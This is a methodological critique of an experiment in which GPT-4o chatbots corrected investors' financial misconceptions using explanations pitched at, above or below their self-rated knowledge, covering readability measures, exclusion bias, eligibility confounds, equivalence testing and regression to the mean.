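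The next table shows three of the styles applied to another of the ten misconceptions, that trading costs nothing if the broker charges no commission. The answers are illustrations written for this report, not replies from the study.

| Self-rated level | Illustrative answer | Words | School grade by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A booth that swaps dollars for euros may say it charges no fee. But if you swap your dollars and then swap right back, you end up with less than you started with. The booth keeps the rest. Buying and selling on your app works the same way, so doing it a lot can cost you. | 56 | 3.4 |
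| Middle | Your broker may charge no commission, but each trade still has a cost. At any moment, the price you pay to buy a share or an ETF is slightly higher than the price you would get for selling it. That gap is called the spread, and it adds up if you trade often. | 53 | 5.5 |
| Highest | Zero commission removes only the explicit component of transaction costs. A marketable order still pays the effective half-spread, plus price impact if it is large relative to depth. At high turnover, the cumulative drag can exceed any plausible alpha. | 39 | 10.7 |

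All three answers explain that an investor buys at a slightly higher price than she could sell at and loses the difference. The top answer adds that a large order moves the price against the person who places it. The bottom answer is the longest because it replaces a technical term with a story. The study's prompts limited each reply to three or four sentences, which left little room for such stories.

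The last column uses the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs. As given in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), it is

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The formula ranks the answers in the right order but badly underestimates the difficulty of the top one. It rates that answer as readable by a tenth or eleventh grader, though few people that age know what a half-spread is. The formula counts syllables and sentence lengths, so it rates short technical words such as "spread" or "depth" as easy.

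### Whether models hit the level

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could explain the same thing to people with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Every question began with "why", such as "Why do leaves change colour in the fall?" Raters read GPT-4's explanations for 400 questions without knowing the intended level, and judged which level each explanation suited. The majority judgment matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Raters thought most of the explanations suited high school readers.

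For comparison, the researchers searched the web for answers to 40 of the questions. They took elementary answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and graduate-level answers from research papers. The raters placed 79% of these answers at the intended level. This result may somewhat favour the human-selected answers, since raters may recognise the level of a research paper passage from its style alone.

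Joshi and colleagues then asked adults with each level of education whether the explanations were useful to them. An explanation counted as informative only if the reader said that it contained a new concept and that they could connect it to something they already knew. GPT-4's explanations were about 20% less informative than the ones from the web, even though the researchers used only those that raters had already placed at the right level. For readers with graduate degrees in physics, GPT-4 gave an informative explanation at their own level for just 19% of questions. Part of the problem may be that education is a rough proxy for knowledge, because a physicist can be an expert on one "why" question and a beginner on the next.

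GPT-4 changed its writing between levels. Its graduate explanations averaged 8.5 sentences and its elementary ones 4.6, and the graduate ones used a larger share of uncommon words. But the readability scores for all three levels overlapped, mostly falling between high school and college. Three smaller models showed a similar overlap.

Panigrahi and August tested newer models on a harder task. Each model answered 98 scientific questions for readers at five levels, from a college student to a senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra time to reason did best on jargon, increasing it at every step for 46% of the questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so for 5%. If jargon varied at random, the five versions would fall in the right order for about one question in 120. The 46% rate is therefore far better than chance, but too low for a user to rely on the model to match jargon to their level.

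The best model raised jargon from the first level to the second for 99% of questions, but from the fourth to the fifth for only 77%. When Panigrahi and August used more widely spaced labels, from a child to an expert, its success across all five levels rose from 46% to 80%.

With the original labels, jargon, facts and length all increased at every step for only 17% of questions. That standard may be too strict, since a good simple explanation is sometimes longer than a technical one.

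People who used the slider noticed the weak separation too. Thirteen of the 16 liked being able to choose, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct, and six complained that some neighbouring levels felt much the same. The slider ran on GPT-5 mini, one of the weaker models in the test.

Ross and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is older than every model in the slider study. However, their prompt gave it more help by listing particular words to use and avoid, while the other two teams mostly named an audience. The top and bottom styles are also very far apart, so GPT-4o could probably write clearly different explanations for a quantitative analyst and for someone who has never thought about investing. It is much less certain whether it could do so for a slightly above-average investor and a well-informed one, and the matched arm depended on such distinctions.

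### Measuring the text that users read

An experiment on matching should therefore measure the level delivered as well as the level requested. Ross and colleagues report no measure of how demanding the chatbot's replies were. If GPT-4o wrote too technically when it tried to match an average investor, the matched and above-level explanations would have been more alike than planned, and similar corrections in the two arms would partly reflect similar texts. If it wrote too simply for well-informed investors, the matched arm would have included some below-level explanations, and the true disadvantage of pitching too low could be larger than estimated.

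Researchers could use the saved conversations to check whether the chatbot's replies suited their intended readers. They could count the jargon and the facts in each reply, and ask raters who don't know the chatbot's instructions to guess the intended reader, as Joshi and colleagues did. A readability formula would be easy to add, but it would be a poor substitute for these measures because it misses short technical words.

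The check should cover the whole conversation. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) examined LLM tutors told to write for beginner, intermediate or advanced learners. Their messages were simplest for beginners and most complex for advanced learners, but the differences shrank as the conversation went on, until the levels largely overlapped. Another model played the student, so the pattern might differ with human learners. Participants in the financial study sent at least three relevant messages, and a chatbot that started with a middle schooler's vocabulary may have slipped into ordinary financial language by its third reply.

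Researchers can also try to correct an explanation's level before the user sees it. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) argues that a single prompt does not reliably control reading level, and proposes measuring each draft and revising it when it misses the target. The method also checks content separately, because a model can make a text score as easier just by leaving things out.

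## The experiment that compared matched, above-level and below-level explanations

Ross and colleagues began varying the level of explanation because of a gap in their first study. Participants who ranked themselves below average among investors moved 57 points away from their misconception, while those who ranked themselves above average moved only 41.

The raw difference of 17 points probably understates the gap. Adjusting for initial belief in a regression raises it to 23 points, which implies that the above-average group started with ratings about 11 points higher. Their ratings therefore had more room to fall, yet fell less. The 95% interval for the adjusted gap is wide, from about 2 to 43 points, partly because only about one in six participants claimed to be above average. Another regression, which uses the whole sample, including people who called themselves average, finds 6.3 points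 less correction for each step up the seven-level scale, with an interval from about 2 to 11.

The less knowledgeable users also thought better of the chatbot. They agreed more with its recommendation, found it more convincing and liked it more.

The chatbot's style could explain this pattern. The chatbot gave everyone the same plain answers, which people who follow the markets closely may have found too basic to take seriously. But these people might also be hard to persuade in any style, because they have more arguments for their view or trust their own judgment more. The first study couldn't separate these explanations because its users differed in knowledge but all got the same style, so the researchers had to vary the style.

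### Who could be in which arm

For the third study, Ross and colleagues recruited 477 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants were 25 to 65 years old, lived in the United States, spoke fluent English and worked full-time. They earned $12 an hour. Nobody could take part in more than one of the three studies.

The procedure followed the earlier studies, except that the chatbot's style depended on both the participant's self-rating and their assigned arm. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the matched, above-level or below-level arm, but participants could enter a mismatched arm only if they were at least three levels away from the style the chatbot would use there. The above-level chatbot always used the top style, so only people at the four lowest levels qualified for that arm. The below-level chatbot always used the bottom style,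 so only people at the four highest levels qualified.

For example, an investor might rank herself slightly above average, at the fifth level, and believe that all S&P 500 index funds are interchangeable. In the matched arm, the chatbot might tell her that the funds hold the same shares but have different expense ratios, which reduce her total return every year. In the below-level arm, it might tell her that two shops can sell the same cereal at different prices, without mentioning funds. She could not be in the above-level arm because she is only two levels from the top.

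| Arm | Chatbot's style | Self-rated levels that qualified | Recruited | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | The user's own level | 1 to 7 | 222 | 97 |
| Above-level | Level 7, the quantitative analyst | 1 to 4 | 130 | 92 |
| Below-level | Level 1, the middle schooler | 4 to 7 | 125 | 100 |

Everyone qualified for the matched arm, which may be why it started out the largest, although the relevance filter then removed more than half of it. The above-level arm included only investors who rated themselves average or below average, and the below-level arm included only those who rated themselves average or above average. Only people who rated themselves average could therefore end up in any of the three arms.

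In the two mismatched arms, GPT-4o received the user's self-rating and an instruction to "DELIBERATELY MISMATCH" that level without saying so. The above-level prompt specified "extremely formal" concepts and terminology, and the below-level prompt specified casual, everyday language, so the arms differed in formality as well as difficulty.

Most of the other instructions were the same in all three arms. As printed in the paper's appendix, however, only the matched prompt includes the claim that the chatbot should argue for. This probably made little difference, because the model could work out the claim from the misconception and the reasons against it, and the above-level arm did well without the extra line.

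### How far each arm moved

Participants in the matched arm moved an average of 54.4 points away from their misconception. Those in the below-level arm moved less than half as far (28.7 points less), while those in the above-level arm moved 12.5 points more than the matched arm.

The next table gives these results with their uncertainty. The last row follows from the other figures in the paper's regression, which covers 283 of the 289 people analysed.

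| Result | Points of correction | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, average | 54.4 | 5.8 | 43 to 66 |
| Below-level compared with matched | 28.7 fewer | 7.3 | 14 to 43 fewer |
| Above-level compared with matched | 12.5 more | 8.2 | 4 fewer to 29 more |
| Above-level compared with below-level | 41.2 more | 7.3 | 27 to 55 more |

The interval for the below-level arm excludes both a tie with the matched arm and a small penalty, since even its lower end is a penalty of 14 points, about a quarter of the matched correction. The interval for the above-level arm includes a tie, ranging from 4 points worse than matched explanations to almost 29 points better.

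Differences in initial belief account for little of this. When Ross and colleagues adjust for them, the below-level arm is 26.5 points behind the matched arm and the above-level arm is 11.2 points ahead. Comparing the adjusted and unadjusted figures also gives a rough estimate of each arm's average starting and final belief. The matched arm went from about +54 to neutral. The above-level arm went from about +57 to -10, so its average participant finished by mildly disagreeing with the misconception. The below-level arm went from about +49 to +23, so its average participant still believed the misconception.

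These figures may overstate the effect of the below-level explanations, because the third study had no distractor arm. If ratings would have fallen by about 10 points anyway, as in the second study, the below-level explanations accounted for only about 16 points of the drop and the matched ones for about 44.

The 41-point difference between the two mismatched arms is the largest in the experiment and the hardest to attribute to style, because average investors were the only group in both arms. In the first study, people who ranked themselves higher changed their minds less even though everyone got the same style, so some of the 41 points may come from who was in each arm.

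### Minus signs that mean correction

All these results have the opposite sign in the paper's regression table: -54.39 for the matched arm, 28.65 for the below-level difference and -12.53 for the above-level difference. Yet the outcome named in the note under the table is "belief shift (signed magnitude)", the measure on which correction is positive.

Under that definition, matched explanations would have strengthened people's belief in their misconceptions by 54 points. The average initial belief in the third study was about +54, so the average final belief would have been about +108, on a scale that ends at 100. Negative entries must therefore mean correction, and the positive entry for the below-level arm means that it corrected less. Someone who trusted the note would conclude that the below-level chatbot was the most effective.

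The table that compares above-average with below-average users in the first study shows the same problem more plainly. According to its note, positive numbers are corrective, but the entry for the below-average group is -57.49. The estimate of 6.3 points per level comes from a third table, where the note gives the same rule and the signs match it. Readers therefore have to check the signs in each table separately.

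### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

Ross and colleagues call the above-level and matched arms statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.127). That is correct by the usual standard of p < 0.05, but it does not show that the two styles work equally well.

The calculation behind a p-value of 0.127 assumes that there is no difference, so the result is not a 12.7% chance that there is none. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation also assumes that everything else behind the analysis holds, including the way researchers formed the groups and decided whom to keep. Problems with those steps can therefore make the p-value misleading.

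Greenland and colleagues also point out that the estimate is the value that fits the data best, which here is an advantage of 12.5 points for the above-level arm. A true advantage of 25 points would fit the data as well as no advantage, because both are 12.5 points from the estimate.

Researchers who want to show that two treatments are about equally good can use an equivalence test, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. They first decide the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the data rule out a difference that large in each direction. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the limits they chose.

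The 90% interval for the above-level arm's correction runs from 1 point less than the matched arm's to 26 points more. If differences of up to 10 points are too small to matter, since ratings in the second study fell by about that much without any argument, the lower end of the interval is within the limit and the upper end is far past it. Calling the two styles equivalent would mean dismissing a difference of 26 points, which is nearly half of the matched arm's correction. The data are fairly good evidence that the above-level arm did not do much worse than the matched arm, but they leave open whether it did much better.

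### What users thought of the chatbot

Participants in the below-level arm rated the chatbot less convincing, less competent and less useful than those in the matched arm did. Ratings in the matched and above-level arms were close, and the results for beliefs followed the same pattern across the three arms.

The above-level and matched arms did not differ reliably on five ratings: agreement with the chatbot's recommendation (p = 0.28), usefulness (p = 0.37), how convincing the chatbot was (p = 0.58), how convincing its recommendation was (p = 0.70) and competence (p = 0.85). For the reasons above, these results don't prove that the ratings were equal. Still, there is no clear sign that people who knew little about investing found the chatbot useless when it used a quantitative analyst's vocabulary, though that might have been expected.

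The exception was that users in the matched arm felt more intellectually challenged than those in either mismatched arm (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). This is surprising, because an average investor should find talk of asset-pricing models harder than the language of the financial news. Participants may have understood "challenged" to mean that the chatbot had engaged with their thinking, not that its answers were hard to follow. Feeling more challenged did not go along with a larger change in belief, since users in the above-level arm felt less challenged than those in the matched arm but changed their beliefs at least as much on average.

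Basic explanations do not always put off people who know a subject. In *I don't know anything about laptops!* (Schott, Hienert and colleagues, 2026), 251 people used one of four versions of a digital shopping assistant. One version gave only technical recommendations, such as 8 to 16 GB of RAM. The others added a label such as "mid-range", a sentence on what the part does (RAM helps a laptop handle several tasks at once), or both. Novices found the versions with explanations more helpful and felt they had learned more from them. Among people who rated themselves as experts, ratings did not differ significantly between the four versions.

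The shopping assistant added simple sentences but kept the technical recommendation, while the below-level financial chatbot could not use financial terms. An expert can skip a sentence about what RAM does, but an investor who wants to know how a fund's fees affect her return can't learn that from a story about cereal. The below-level chatbot's poor ratings may therefore reflect missing content more than simple language. The comparison is only suggestive, because Schott and colleagues measured impressions of a shopping assistant and did not try to correct anyone's beliefs.

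### A penalty on one side only

Taken at face value, the experiment shows that an explanation pitched far too low corrects a misconception much less than a matched one. It does not show that a matched explanation works better than one pitched far too high, and the estimated effect was larger for the one pitched too high.

Ross and colleagues conclude that correction requires "sufficient alignment between response complexity and user sophistication", which suggests that a chatbot is less persuasive when its explanations are either too simple or too complex for the user. Their data support this only for explanations that are too simple. As far as belief change goes, the results give designers no reason to avoid explanations above the user's level.

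*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a set of experiments on charity appeals, found a similar asymmetry. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one of two studies.

The financial experiment also tested only large mismatches. Everyone in a mismatched arm was at least three levels away from the chatbot's style, which was always one of the two extremes. An ordinary chatbot that misjudges a user is more likely to be off by a level or two. The harm from a mismatch might grow steadily with its size, or it might appear only when the chatbot sounds as if it is talking to a child. In the second case, a chatbot could avoid most of the harm without estimating the user's level.

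The second study gives some reason to think that matching may not be much better than ordinary plain language. Its corrective chatbot used the same plain language with everyone and lowered ratings by about 59 points for a participant with an average initial belief. The matched chatbot in the third study, which had seven carefully described styles, lowered them by 54. The participants were different people, so this is much weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned arms. But both studies recruited the same kind of participant and used the same ten misconceptions, model and relevance filter, so the matched arm should have produced the larger drop if matching were much better.

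## What the experiment cannot rule out

The below-level chatbot corrected false beliefs much less than the matched one. Attributing this difference to the chatbot's level requires assuming that the people in the two arms were alike and that their chatbots differed only in how well they suited the user. The procedure, prompts and sample tables that Ross and colleagues published give reasons to doubt both assumptions. The objections about exclusions, eligibility, the missing neutral arm and the extreme prompts are inferences from that published design, and Ross and colleagues do not report them as problems. They acknowledge other limits, including their use of a single model and their reliance on people's own ratings.

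### Who the relevance filter removed

The relevance filter kept only participants who sent at least three messages that an LLM judged to be on-topic. It removed 117 people from the matched arm, 33 from the above-level arm and 19 from the below-level arm. After a few smaller exclusions, 44% of the people recruited for the matched arm remained, compared with 71% for the above-level arm and 80% for the below-level arm.

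Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Participants' self-rated knowledge doesn't explain them either, because people at every level qualified for at least one of the mismatched arms, where most participants passed the filter. The matched arm kept the smallest share of its participants of any group, below the 57% in the first study and the 76% in the corrective arm of the second. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the matched arm's chatbot gave people less to argue with, or something went wrong in running that arm.

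Random assignment made the arms alike at the start, but the filter then selected people by what they did during the conversation, which the chatbot's style could influence. In a hypothetical case, 44 of every 100 people in each arm are keen to discuss their belief and move 54 points whatever style the chatbot uses, while the other 56 don't move at all. In the matched arm, only the keen people send three messages, so the average among those who pass the filter is 54. In the below-level arm, the easy replies keep 36 of the others talking long enough to pass the filter too, which pulls the average down to 30. The gap between the arms is then almost as large as the real one, even though the chatbot's level has no effect on anyone's belief.

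The bias could also go in the opposite direction. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that selecting people by something the treatment may have affected can distort a result in any direction and by any amount. They found this practice, or the related one of adjusting for such a factor in a regression, in 35 of 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals. Ross and colleagues preregistered their filter, so they can't have chosen it to improve their results, but it can still leave them with groups that differ.

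The filter may also have removed people who understood the argument. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, point out that engaged people sometimes fail such checks, inattentive people sometimes pass them by luck, and the treatment may change how often each happens. In one experiment they discuss, people read tips on how to spot false news. About 82% of the readers passed each of three comprehension questions, but only 66% passed all three. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66% had understood the tips.

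In the financial study, a participant whose mind changed after the first reply might have thanked the chatbot and stopped, and the filter would then have excluded her. Such people probably exist, since a single message achieved most of the effect of a full conversation in *Just the Facts*. If the filter excluded many of them from the matched arm, that arm's true advantage could be at least as large as the published one.

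### A stress test for the missing people

The paper does not report how far the excluded people moved. A simple stress test is to assume that they did not move at all and to recalculate each arm's average for everyone recruited:

$$\text{average for everyone} = \frac{\text{number analysed}}{\text{number recruited}} \times \text{average for those analysed}$$

With this adjustment, the matched arm falls from 54.4 points to about 24 (97/222 × 54.4), the above-level arm from 67 to 47, and the below-level arm from 26 to 21. The matched arm's lead over the below-level arm shrinks from 29 points to 3, and chance could easily produce a 3-point lead.

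The next table adds some less severe assumptions. All figures are points of correction.

| Assumption about the excluded people | Matched | Above-level | Below-level | Matched arm's lead over below-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved as far as the others in their arm | 54 | 67 | 26 | 29 |
| Moved half as far | 39 | 57 | 23 | 16 |
| Moved 10 points, as after the distractor task | 29 | 50 | 23 | 7 |
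| Did not move | 24 | 47 | 21 | 3 |

Each row is an assumption, and nothing published shows which is closest to the truth. The matched arm stays ahead in every row. If the excluded people moved by the same amount in every arm, they would have to have moved about 9 points further into their misconceptions to erase its lead. But a lead of 3 points is a much weaker reason to build a chatbot that adapts to its users than a lead of 29.

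The exclusions can't explain the above-level arm's success. It lost a larger share of its participants than the below-level arm, yet had the largest correction under every assumption. In the imaginary example with keen and indifferent people, an arm that kept 71% of its participants would average about 33 points, half the above-level arm's result. Counting the excluded people as unmoved widens the above-level arm's lead over the matched arm from 12.5 points to 24.

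*Just the Facts*, a study of conspiracy beliefs by Costello and colleagues, used the same kind of check for people who quit partway through. It had no final rating for 26 people (5.1% of the full-conversation arm, 0.8% of the single-message arm and 2.4% of the control arm). Assuming that their beliefs had not changed reduced the estimated effect of the conversation only from 13.1 to 12.5 points, because so few people were missing. In the financial study, results for more than half of the matched arm are missing and have to be filled in.

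In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested conversations about the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Their main analysis assumed that participants who dropped out had not changed their beliefs. They also kept 34 conversations in which the chatbot wrongly denied Kirk's murder, because removing them could have made the experimental groups differ.

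They also calculated Lee bounds, which do not require a guess about each missing person. This method removes people from the arm that kept more of them until both arms have kept the same share. Researchers do this twice, once removing the people with the largest changes and once removing those with the smallest, to get the lowest and highest plausible effects. For the financial study, that would mean removing about 45 of the 100 people in the below-level arm. If their belief shifts roughly followed a bell curve, with the spread that the published standard errors imply, the matched arm would be anywhere from about 3 points behind to 60 points ahead. That range is too wide to be useful, and it barely includes the possibility of no advantage.

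Ross and colleagues could probably replace all these assumptions with data. They removed people with unusual completion times before they applied the relevance filter, which suggests that those who failed it had finished the survey and rated their belief again. Comparing everyone by assigned arm would show how much the filter matters. The sample size also needs explaining. The exclusions left 289 people, but the paper's table of initial beliefs for this study covers 339, which doesn't match the number remaining after any step of the exclusions.

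### Different people in each arm

The arms would have contained different people even without the filter, because the three-level rule allowed only people at levels 1 to 4 into the above-level arm and only people at levels 4 to 7 into the below-level arm. In the first study, less knowledgeable people changed their minds more, although everyone got the same style. If they did so again, this would produce the observed order, with the above-level arm first, the matched arm second and the below-level arm last, even if the chatbot's level had no effect.

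The first study also gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Correction in that study fell by 6.3 points for each level up the scale. If the participants in each arm of the third study were spread evenly over the qualifying levels, the average level would be 2.5 in the above-level arm, 4 in the matched arm and 5.5 in the below-level arm. The difference in participants alone would then put the above-level arm about 9.5 points (1.5 levels × 6.3) ahead of the matched arm and the below-level arm the same distance behind it.

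The above-level arm actually finished 12.5 points ahead, and the below-level arm 28.7 points behind. The difference in participants could therefore account for about three quarters of the above-level arm's lead but only a third of the below-level arm's deficit. This estimate is imprecise because the 95% interval for the decline per level runs from about 2 to 11 points, so the effect of the participants could be anywhere from 3 to 16 points in each direction. The paper also does not report how many people at each level were in each arm. Still, eligibility alone is unlikely to explain the below-level result. It could explain much of what remains if the filter also exaggerated the gap.

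A defender of the study could reply that the pattern in the first study may be an effect of level, because the chatbot's plain answers may have been too basic for people who follow the markets. If so, the 6.3 points per level partly measure the harm done by overly basic answers, and subtracting them from the third study's result would remove some of the effect the study was designed to detect.

The data weakly support this reply. In the first study, people who ranked themselves above average moved 41 points when the chatbot used plain language. People in the below-level arm moved only 26 points, even though that arm also included average investors, who should have been easier to persuade. This difference would make sense if middle-school language did harm that ordinary plain language did not. But only about 40 people in the first study ranked themselves above average, so the difference could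 be due to chance.

Average investors qualified for all three arms, so if Ross and colleagues assigned them at random, comparing only these people would remove the eligibility problem. They could also compare the below-level arm with matched participants at levels 4 to 7, and the above-level arm with matched participants at levels 1 to 4. None of their published regressions for the third study makes these comparisons or includes the self-rating. Only adding the self-rating to a regression would be less convincing because nobody at levels 1 to 3 heard a below-level explanation, so the result would depend on assuming that they would have followed the same trend as everyone else.

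The filter would remain a problem in all these comparisons, as would the limits of the scale, which does not allow an explanation three levels below a beginner or three levels above an expert. The apparent asymmetry between too simple and too complex therefore comes from giving simple explanations to people who thought they knew a fair amount and technical ones to people who mostly thought they knew little. Confident investors might react badly to an obvious mismatch in either direction.

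### A benefit of matching or a cost of mismatching?

A 29-point gap can arise because matching helps, because talking down to people hurts, or for both reasons. The third study cannot separate these effects because it had no neutral arm in which the chatbot argued just as hard but used one ordinary style for everyone.

Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, included a neutral advert in an experiment on political values. They recruited 1,101 American adults, with about equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each person saw one of three adverts for a fictional charity that worked to reduce crime and improve relations between the police and the public. The liberal advert offered services such as education to people with criminal records, the conservative advert offered to set up neighbourhood watch groups, and the neutral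 advert described programmes developed with community leaders.

Among moderately liberal people, the conservative advert made attitudes to the charity 1.05 standard deviations worse than the neutral advert did, while the liberal advert made them only 0.07 standard deviations better. Without the neutral advert, the researchers would have seen a gap of 1.12 standard deviations and might have credited it to matching, although almost all of it came from the harm done by the mismatched advert. Across most of the political spectrum, the neutral advert did at least as well as the matched one. Matched adverts were reliably better only for people near the two ends.

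If explanation levels work like this, a chatbot could get nearly all the benefit by avoiding a style that puts people off, without working out what each user knows. The plain-language chatbot in the second financial study and the matched chatbot in the third had similar results, which would fit this account, but the exclusions from the matched arm make its average uncertain.

The political result may not carry over to finance. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues designed their adverts to provoke a clash, describing the charity's goals in openly political terms when American liberals and conservatives were deeply divided. They caution that other kinds of message may work differently and note that earlier research generally supports matching messages to people's motives. An explanation that is too simple may annoy a knowledgeable investor, but she can accept it without supporting the opposing political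 side.

In *Social values as arguments*, a small experiment with 60 participants, the effect came mainly from the benefit of matching values rather than the harm of mismatching them. Participants rated the arguments' persuasiveness at 6.48 on average when the values involved were similar, 6.02 when they were unrelated and 5.75 when they were opposed. The difference between similar and unrelated values was statistically reliable, but the difference between unrelated and opposed values was not. Because the balance between benefit and harm can vary this much between experiments, evidence about values can't establish whether the gap in the financial study came from the benefit of matching or the harm of mismatching.

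### Forbidden words and missing content

The two mismatched chatbots also had unusually extreme instructions. Both had to make the mismatch jarring, and the one pitched below the user's level had to argue without financial terms.

The below-level prompt included the finance professors' reasons but restricted the model to a middle schooler's vocabulary, which could have removed evidence as well as difficult words. Its example phrases were about not putting all your eggs in one basket, leaving money alone so that it can grow, and watching out for fees. None of them addresses the most common misconception in the study, that better-run companies are always better stocks to buy.

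Missing evidence could be enough to weaken a correction. When Costello and colleagues banned evidence from the conspiracy conversations, belief fell about a third as much as in the original version. In the below-level arm, the correction was a little under half as large as in the matched arm. The restrictions differed, so the similar numbers don't establish a common cause, but they do show that the below-level chatbot might have persuaded less even if nobody had found its tone unsuitable.

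A fairer comparison would keep the facts constant and change only the wording. For example, a chatbot could explain hidden trading costs without technical terms by saying that you pay slightly more for a share than you would get by selling it straight away. Even that sentence would break the below-level chatbot's rules if "share" counts as a financial term. The study therefore combined a mismatch in level with a severe loss of vocabulary and content, so its result may not apply to an explanation that is simple but complete.

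Results for level 1 participants in the matched arm could help show whether the style itself or the mismatch was the problem, which the overall averages can't. These participants received the same middle-school style, with the same forbidden words, as everyone in the below-level arm. Their beliefs should also have changed little if the style was the problem, but about as much as those of other matched participants if the mismatch was. The paper does not report results by level, and very few people may have placed themselves at level 1.

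Milder mismatches might do less damage. In another experiment by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, 689 Americans read about a chance to volunteer at a recycling facility. The drawbacks they read about were either general or in conflict with one of their motives for volunteering, such as learning something or pleasing friends. Compared with general drawbacks, a conflict with a less important motive worsened attitudes by 0.57 standard deviations, and a conflict with an important one worsened them by 0.86. If explanation levels follow a similar pattern, a chatbot that misjudges someone by one or two levels would lose part of what the below-level arm lost. But a conflict with someone's motives is quite different from an explanation at the wrong level.

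### What a rating right after the chat can show

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people reported believing, not what people did with their money. They add that these reports could mislead, because participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly, and because extreme ratings tend to become milder anyway.

Both problems matter more for the size of the correction in each arm than for the differences between arms. Initial beliefs were fairly similar across the arms, so ratings should have drifted down by similar amounts. All three chatbots also argued in the same direction, so participants who wanted to oblige would have had the same clue about what was expected. Costello and colleagues, in their work on the two shootings, cite earlier research that found such compliance is not a meaningful problem in anonymous online experiments. A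 jarring style could still have made people less willing to oblige, which would have made the mismatched arms look worse.

A lower rating does not show that someone understood the argument. An average investor who can't follow a reply about factor loadings may still conclude that an expert disagrees with her and lower her rating. The third study had no comprehension test, so it can't show whether the above-level chatbot taught people anything. Its strong result might reflect learning or deference, which could lead to different decisions the next time that person chooses a fund.

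Corrections from matched and above-level explanations could also last for different lengths of time. In the third study, participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation, and there was no follow-up. The evidence that corrections last for 10 days comes from the first study, where the chatbot used plain language with everyone. A person who understands why a well-run company can be overpriced can work through the reasoning again later, while someone who trusted an impressive answer may remember only that she once changed her rating. If so, matched explanations could be more effective than above-level ones after a few weeks, though this is only conjecture.

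Each participant also discussed only the misconception she rated highest. Ross and colleagues say this may make the average correction look larger than it would be for more typical beliefs. The study therefore can't show how much the level of the chatbot's explanations matters when someone is only mildly mistaken, which is probably the more common case.

All the participants were Americans on Prolific, and all the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. That model was already outdated when the study appeared in 2026. *Just the Facts*, from the same year, used GPT-5.2 in its second experiment. A newer model might put more evidence into simple words, which would reduce the disadvantage of pitching explanations too low. It might also judge the seven levels more accurately, which would make matching more useful. An experiment with one model can't show which of these changes would matter more.

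## How initial belief strength changes the correction, and the regressions that estimate it

Each participant in the financial studies discussed the misconception she rated highest, but those ratings ranged from mild agreement to +100. Researchers can therefore test whether the level of an explanation matters as much for weak believers as for strong ones. Using a regression, Ross and colleagues estimate that matched explanations beat below-level ones by about 11 points for a person who starts at +20 and by about 50 points for a person who starts at +100, but the estimate is very uncertain. Strong believers also tend to move further than weak ones for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

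### Why high ratings fall without any argument

Suppose an investor would rate three of the ten statements at +45 on an average day. Her answers vary a little with her mood and with how she reads the wording, so today she gives them +60, +45 and +30. The researchers pick the one at +60 for discussion. When she rates it again, her answer will probably be close to +45, so her belief will seem to have fallen by about 15 points even if nobody has argued with her.

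This is regression to the mean. An unusually high rating is more likely to contain an upward error than a downward one, and the next rating probably won't repeat the error. Francis Galton discovered the pattern in family heights when he found that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than themselves, and short parents have taller ones. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* explains that the expected change is larger when the initial value is more extreme, and that without an equivalent comparison group researchers can easily mistake this change for the effect of a programme.

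McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, looked for this pattern among 967 people in New Zealand who answered a questionnaire about their drinking twice, six months apart. Those with higher scores the first time tended to show larger falls. The researchers wanted to know why control groups in trials of brief counselling often report drinking less. One theory was that being asked about their drinking makes people cut down, but some of the fall may be regression to the mean.

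The ends of the scale have a similar effect. Any random variation in the second answer of a person who starts at +100 counts as a fall, because she can't go higher, while a person at +20 can vary in both directions. The person at +20 also has less belief to lose, so a chatbot that brings both people to neutral lowers her rating by only 20 points and the other person's by 100, even if it is equally successful with both.

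### Two regressions of the same data

Researchers usually deal with different starting points by putting the initial belief into the regression. They can use it to predict either the final rating or the change in the rating. The model for the final rating is

$$\text{Final}_i = a + b \times \text{Initial}_i + c \times \text{Treatment}_i + \text{error}_i$$

Subtracting the initial rating from both sides turns it into the model for the change:

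$$\text{Final}_i - \text{Initial}_i = a + (b - 1) \times \text{Initial}_i + c \times \text{Treatment}_i + \text{error}_i$$

The slope for the initial belief is now exactly 1 lower, and everything else is the same. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that the treatment effect $c$ keeps its value, confidence interval and p-value.

Suppose $b$ is 0.87. If two people in the same arm start 10 points apart, the one with the higher initial rating ends 8.7 points above the other on average. Her rating has fallen by 1.3 points more for a 10-point difference in initial rating, so the slope in the model for the change is -0.13. A paper that reports 0.87 for the final rating therefore agrees with one that reports -0.13 for the change.

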